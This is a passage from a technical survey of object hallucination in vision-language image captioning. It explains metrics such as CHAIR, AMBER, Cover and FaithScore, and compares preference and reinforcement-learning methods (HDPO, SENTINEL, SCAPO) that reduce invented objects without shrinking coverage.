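Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, built a larger benchmark on the same idea. (They are a different team from the Wangs in earlier sections.) For each of 1,004 images, people listed all the visible objects, including background ones such as the floor. The lists cover 337 kinds of object, compared with 80 in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that researchers often use for CHAIR. For a single caption, AMBER calculates

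$$\text{CHAIR}=\frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{Cover}=\frac{\text{real objects mentioned}}{\text{objects in the image}},$$

and a third score, Hal, which is 1 if the caption has any invented object and 0 otherwise. The benchmark reports the average of each score over all captions. One minus CHAIR is the factual precision of the object mentions, and Cover is coverage with the checklist already written.

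Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, combine precision and coverage into one caption score, their harmonic mean. If a caption mentions T objects, F of them real, and the image contains G objects, the score is

$$\frac{2F}{T+G}.$$

This is F1@K with K set to the number of objects in the image. Suppose the photograph of Helvig's study contains ten objects:

| Objects in the caption | CHAIR | Cover | Hal | Caption score |
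|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 real | 0% | 20% | 0 | 33 |
| 5 real, 1 invented | 17% | 50% | 1 | 63 |
| 9 real, 3 invented | 25% | 90% | 1 | 82 |

The caption with three invented objects has the best caption score. Like F1@K, this score allows a lot of guessing. At a score of 82, a model gains on average by mentioning any object that is more than 41% likely to be in the image.

Matching words to a list also causes some errors. Wang and colleagues note that AMBER's software can count the colour orange as the fruit, or the "water" in "water bottle" as an invented object. Object lists also don't show whether a caption gives the wrong colour or puts a lamp on the wrong side of a desk.

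*FAITHSCORE* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) also checks these details, applying FActScore's claim-by-claim approach to images. ChatGPT picks out the parts of an answer that describe the image and splits them into claims about objects, colours, numbers and relations. A vision model then judges whether the image supports each claim, and the score is the share of claims judged to be supported. Measured against human labels, ChatGPT identified the descriptive parts correctly 91% of the time, and the best vision model judged 85% of the claims correctly. If only one claim in twenty is false, the checker's mistakes will outnumber the fabrications, so small differences in FaithScore mean little.

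### Early evidence on longer captions

The first results on caption length are out of date because the models are from 2023. Wang and colleagues cut captions off at different points and found that Cover and Hal both rose with length. This was bound to happen, since a longer piece of the same caption can't contain fewer objects, real or invented.

Their comparison of complete captions shows why Hal, the share of captions containing an invention, can mislead. GPT-4V invented a smaller share of its objects than Qwen-VL did (4.6% against 5.5%), but its Hal score was worse (30.7% against 23.6%). It also covered more of the objects in the images (67.1% against 49.4%), and Hal, like any all-or-nothing score, penalised it for saying more.

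A better test is whether the share of invented objects rises. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model common in this research, on AMBER's images. When the prompt asked for 800 words, CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, rose from 7.6% with the usual prompt to 9.0%. Cover, the share of the image's objects that the description mentions, rose only from 51.8% to 54.4%. If we treat these averages as totals, about 30% of the extra objects were invented.

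Invented objects also tend to appear later in captions than real ones. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, studied three vision-language models of the same generation. If someone picked one invented and one real object at random from a model's captions, the invented one would come later in its caption about 71% of the time.

### Length or a lack of material

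In an October 2025 paper, Zheng and colleagues argue that invented objects come late in a description because the model has already named the objects it recognises, rather than because long text itself causes errors. They think the need to keep the description coherent and complete pushes the model to add new content even when it has nothing reliable left to say.

They tested this on 500 COCO images by changing the material available to the model. In one test, they cropped each image to about a third of its area, which left fewer objects to describe. In the other, they put two sentences about the image in the prompt and asked the model to describe other details. Both changes made invented objects appear earlier in the answer, and adding more sentences to the prompt made them appear earlier still.

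The cropping test is the stronger of the two because it adds no text. Adding sentences to the prompt leaves fewer real objects to describe, but it also puts more text before the answer, so the amount of text could also explain the result. However, both tests measured where inventions appeared, not how many there were, and neither kept the image fixed while varying the length of the caption.

The inventions also depended on the image. When Zheng and colleagues used five different prompts to get descriptions of each image, about 70% of the invented mentions involved an object that appeared in at least two of the five answers. Random errors building up over a long text would be unlikely to produce this much repetition.

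Fu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the model increasingly neglects the image as a caption grows because text makes up more of its input and the image less. Zheng and colleagues' measurements give this little support, at least for LLaVA. The share of attention that LLaVA gave to the image was nearly the same for real and invented objects. The location of that attention was more informative, since it concentrated on the relevant part of the image for real objects but was scattered for invented ones, in similar patterns from one invention to the next.

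HalTrapper uses these findings to reduce invention without retraining the model. It first draws out objects the model is likely to invent, for instance by adding "There is also" to the end of a finished caption, or by prompting the model to describe what might lie outside the frame. It then makes those objects less likely as the model generates the real caption. With LLaVA, the share of captions containing an invented object fell from 52.2% to 41.6%. Average caption length (100.8 to 100.0) and the share of real objects mentioned (80.3% to 80.1%) hardly changed.

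Captions can therefore contain fewer invented details without getting shorter. This doesn't confirm the explanation, though, because suppressing a good list of likely inventions should reduce them whatever their cause.

If models invent details because they run out of things to describe, the right length depends on the image. A photograph of a crowded market may contain enough detail for 300 words, while one of a cup on a table may not contain enough for 50. A developer could test this by requesting descriptions of several lengths for each image and comparing images with many and few objects. Precision should drop at shorter lengths for images with few objects. GPT-4o similarly lost accuracy when it had to write more about a single topic.

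### Where preference data comes in

Length bias could affect captions as well as biographies, but a rater who can see the photograph has a better chance of catching an invention. The rater would usually catch an invented dog in the foreground but rarely an invented cup on a distant table. A judge model may struggle to detect the same small objects as the model that wrote the caption.

The early training methods that Fu and colleagues compare don't reveal much about raters' tastes, because researchers constructed the preference pairs instead of asking people to choose:

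- HA-DPO (2023) had ChatGPT correct the model's captions using existing image annotations. The corrected version became the preferred answer and the original the rejected one.
- SeVa (2024) preferred the model's ordinary answer to its answer for a noisy copy of the image.
- BPO used noisy images too, and also inserted errors into good answers to make rejected ones.

None of these labels depends on someone liking long captions. A developer who has real ratings can measure length bias more easily in captions than in text answers. If the images already have object lists, counting the real and invented objects in both captions of a pair takes almost no work. The developer can then run the regression described earlier for reward models, using objects in place of claims.

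Fu and colleagues tested these methods and their own, HDPO, on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each cell in the middle three columns gives two results, the first with the usual prompt and the second with a request for 800 words. The last column is a rough calculation from the averages.

| Training | CHAIR | Cover | Hal | Invented share of the extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% → 9.0% | 51.8% → 54.4% | 35.1% → 45.1% | 30% |
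| HA-DPO | 6.4% → 7.5% | 49.7% → 52.9% | 29.9% → 37.6% | 22% |
| SeVa | 7.4% → 7.5% | 53.4% → 57.8% | 35.6% → 43.4% | 9% |
| BPO | 5.0% → 6.4% | 58.8% → 65.1% | 33.5% → 55.3% | 18% |
| HDPO | 3.3% → 3.4% | 50.2% → 54.7% | 15.8% → 21.4% | 5% |

With SeVa and HDPO, CHAIR hardly rose when the prompt asked for much longer captions, so precision does not have to fall as captions get longer. The number of invented objects still grew, and more captions contained at least one. The comparison would be stronger if it included the captions' actual lengths, since a model may write far fewer than 800 words.

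Preference training could also improve accuracy without reducing content. With the usual prompt, BPO lowered CHAIR by about a third and raised coverage by seven points. Another method, CSR, lowered CHAIR to 3.8%, but coverage fell to 45.0%, so part of the improvement came from including less content.

### Preference pairs for long captions

HDPO includes preference pairs aimed at errors late in a caption. Fu and colleagues took 6,000 detailed captions, each over 300 tokens long, from the ShareGPT4V collection. They cut the last two sentences from each caption and had LLaVA continue from there, with a hint phrase to keep it from finishing quickly. They repeated the continuation three times. The original caption was the preferred answer, and the version with LLaVA's ending was the rejected one.

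Both captions in a pair have the same opening, so DPO can learn only from the endings, where LLaVA is most likely to invent details. Complete captions written separately would also differ in style and in the order of objects.

The other pairs target different weaknesses. For some, the researchers produced the rejected caption by showing the model only the parts of the image it had paid least attention to. For others, they began the prompt with a false description of the image and rejected the answer that went along with it. HDPO used about 22,000 pairs in total.

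| Pairs used | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 14.2% |
| False descriptions only | 51.2% | 15.1% |
| False descriptions and long captions | 28.4% | 7.5% |
| All three kinds | 16.6% | 5.1% |

These results, on COCO images, suggest that the long-caption pairs account for much of the improvement, since adding them halved the invented share. But adding them also doubled the training data, and the comparison doesn't include coverage. The full method's coverage on AMBER fell by 1.6 points with the usual prompt and was slightly above the original model's at 800 words, so brevity explains little of its overall gain.

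HDPO's preferred captions came from a stronger model, GPT-4V. Training a model to prefer answers from a better-informed source backfired in Lin and colleagues' pilot study of biographies. HDPO may have avoided this problem because a captioning model has the image as evidence when it writes. The risk probably returns if the preferred captions describe details too small for the trained model to see.

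### Stopping at the first invented sentence

In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that one invented object can lead to others. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption 300 images and replaced the second sentence with one that contained no invented objects. The model then invented fewer objects and mentioned more real ones afterwards.

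This seems to conflict with the experiment on Harrison Ford's biography, where a planted error did almost no harm to later text. The kind of error may explain the difference. A wrong birth date doesn't suggest further facts, but an invented dining table suggests plates, chairs and glasses. Wang and colleagues found that when an image contained people, or a model had invented them, backpacks and benches were among the objects models most often added. The replacement sentence may also have helped by giving the model a real object to continue from.

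Peng and colleagues turned this finding into a training method called SENTINEL. It builds preference pairs one sentence at a time:

1. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence of a caption.
2. A program extracts the objects from each candidate, and two object detectors look for them in the image. An object counts as invented only if both detectors fail to find it, and as real only if both find it. The program ignores objects on which they disagree.
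3. A sentence with only real objects becomes the preferred answer and a sentence with an invented object becomes the rejected one. The preferred sentence must also mention something from earlier in the caption, so that it follows on naturally.
4. The program adds the preferred sentence to the caption and returns to step 1.

Training uses the ordinary DPO loss and treats the earlier sentences as part of the prompt. After LLaVA was trained on 8,600 pairs, the share of its responses with an invented object fell from 52.7% to 4.3% on Object HalBench, a test of detailed descriptions. On AMBER, CHAIR fell from 8.4% to 2.9% and Hal from 35.5% to 14.6%.

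Two further comparisons support the design. Ordinary DPO on the same number of complete captions left 10.1% of responses with an invention, more than twice SENTINEL's rate. The rate was also higher than SENTINEL's when the earlier sentences used in training contained an invented object (14.3%) or when the model had written them without any filtering (8.6%).

The main results don't include coverage scores. A sentence with one obvious object is more likely to pass both detectors than a sentence with five, so the training pairs may teach the model to mention less. Using a detector as a filter as LLaVA generated text, without any training, lowered the Object HalBench rate only to 33.5%. The trained model may do much better because it learned to recognise its own likely inventions, or because it stopped mentioning doubtful objects. Coverage scores would help distinguish these explanations.

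Peng and colleagues also warn that the method cannot use information about time, so it may not solve the problem in long videos.

### Rewarding each part of a caption

In September 2026, Long and colleagues showed how online reinforcement learning can make a captioning model describe less. GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, gives every word in a caption the same credit. Suppose a caption has five accurate parts and one that mentions a dog that isn't in the image. If the caption's total reward is below the group's average, training makes all six parts less likely. More detailed captions are more likely to include an invention, so the model learns to leave out real objects along with the false ones.

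Their method, SCAPO, splits each caption into parts of sentences and rewards each part separately. With the published settings, the reward for a part is

$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if it mentions any invented object,}\\ -0.1 & \text{if it mentions no object on the list,}\\ +1 & \text{if it mentions at least one new real object,}\\ 0 & \text{if it only repeats real objects.}\end{cases}$$

The rules apply in that order, so a real object can't make up for an invented one in the same part. The reward affects only the words in that part. In the example with the dog, training would reinforce the five accurate parts, if each adds a new object, and discourage only the sixth.

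Suppose a part mentions a single new object that has probability p of being in the image. Its average reward is

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1,$$

which is positive when p is above 50%. The rule therefore encourages the model to mention anything that is more likely than not to be there. A second new object in the same part brings no extra reward but adds a risk of −1, so the safest way to mention several objects is one per part.

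This reward needs a list that covers most of what the model might mention. COCO's labels cover few kinds of object, which would leave many true mentions unrewarded. Long and colleagues built a new dataset, DOPA, from 5,000 COCO images. It covers 160 kinds of object, chosen largely because the model often mentioned them, and marks each as present or absent in every image. A vision model, Qwen3.6-27B, supplied the labels. The number of checkable objects in an average caption rose from 2.73 with COCO's labels to 5.13 with DOPA's. During training, the program only has to look up each object in a table, which takes much less compute than running a judge.

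People checked a sample of 30 labels for each kind of object, and the team revised the instructions and drew a new sample until a sample contained no errors. This check is fairly loose, because a kind of object with 5% of its labels wrong would pass any one round about 21% of the time.

### Results with SCAPO

Long and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SCAPO and several other methods. DAPO is a variant of GRPO. All three reinforcement-learning methods in the table used the DOPA labels. The results are caption scores on AMBER and on COCO images, with the COCO captions scored against both sets of labels.

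| Training | AMBER | COCO labels | DOPA labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 | 64.2 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 70.0 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 51.4 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 78.7 |

GRPO made the model worse on all three measures. On AMBER, the original model covered 64.0% of the objects and invented 4.9% of its mentions. If GRPO didn't raise the invented share, the formula for the caption score implies that coverage fell to about 54% or 55%, given the score of 69.9 after training. Such a drop would be under-answering, which also occurs in text models trained on an all-or-nothing reward.

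Changing what the whole-caption reward measured did not solve the problem. Rewarding only a low share of invented content cut that share to 4%, but coverage collapsed. Using the caption score itself as the reward raised coverage but also raised the invented share to 17%, which is consistent with the score's tolerance of guessing.

SCAPO's gains look less impressive as a remedy for invention once coverage is separated out. The last column is calculated from the other two.

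| Labels | Invented share of mentions | Coverage | Change in the number of invented objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 4.9% → 4.8% | 64.0% → 73.2% | up about 12% |
| COCO | 15.1% → 13.4% | 64.3% → 73.7% | almost none |
| DOPA | 11.8% → 9.4% | 50.5% → 69.6% | up about 7% |

On AMBER, nearly all the improvement came from mentioning more real objects. Raising coverage to 73.2% with no change in the share of invented objects would have raised the score to 82.7, almost exactly SCAPO's result, while removing every invented object but leaving coverage at 64.0% would have raised it only to 78.0. A typical caption mentioned more objects with about the same precision, so it contained slightly more invented objects than before.

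The invented share fell on the other two sets of labels, but the number of inventions didn't. The DOPA result is the least independent of the three, because the test used the same kinds of object and labelling procedure as the training. On MMHal-Bench, where a language model judges whole answers, the share with a hallucination fell from 39.6% to 33.3%, a difference of only six answers out of 96.

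FaithScore is a broader measure because it isn't restricted to a list of objects. When asked for detailed descriptions, the original model made 41.6 claims per answer, compared with 31.7 after GRPO and 24.3 after DAPO. After SCAPO, the model made about as many claims as the original and had a higher FaithScore, which is good evidence that SCAPO avoids under-answering. Since the number of claims stayed about the same while coverage of listed objects rose, the model may have replaced some remarks about colours or positions with mentions of more objects. The reward would encourage this, because a part with no listed object loses 0.1 even if it is true.

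The list of labels used in training affects what the model learns to mention. When Long and colleagues trained SCAPO with COCO's labels instead of DOPA's, coverage of the COCO objects rose from 64.3% to 78.8%, but coverage of DOPA's wider set rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. DOPA's labels gave broader gains, including on AMBER, which has its own list. A developer working with X-rays or product photographs would still need to build a new list.

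SCAPO also worked on a newer model, Qwen3-VL, though the gain was smaller. Qwen3-VL's AMBER caption score rose from 76.0 to 78.8. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores on tests of general ability hardly changed.

A developer who mainly wants fewer invented objects could raise the penalty for them. If the penalty were 3 points instead of 1, mentioning an object would improve the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75%, as with Kalai and colleagues' confidence threshold. Long and colleagues' main results use a penalty of 1, so it is unknown how much a higher penalty would reduce coverage.
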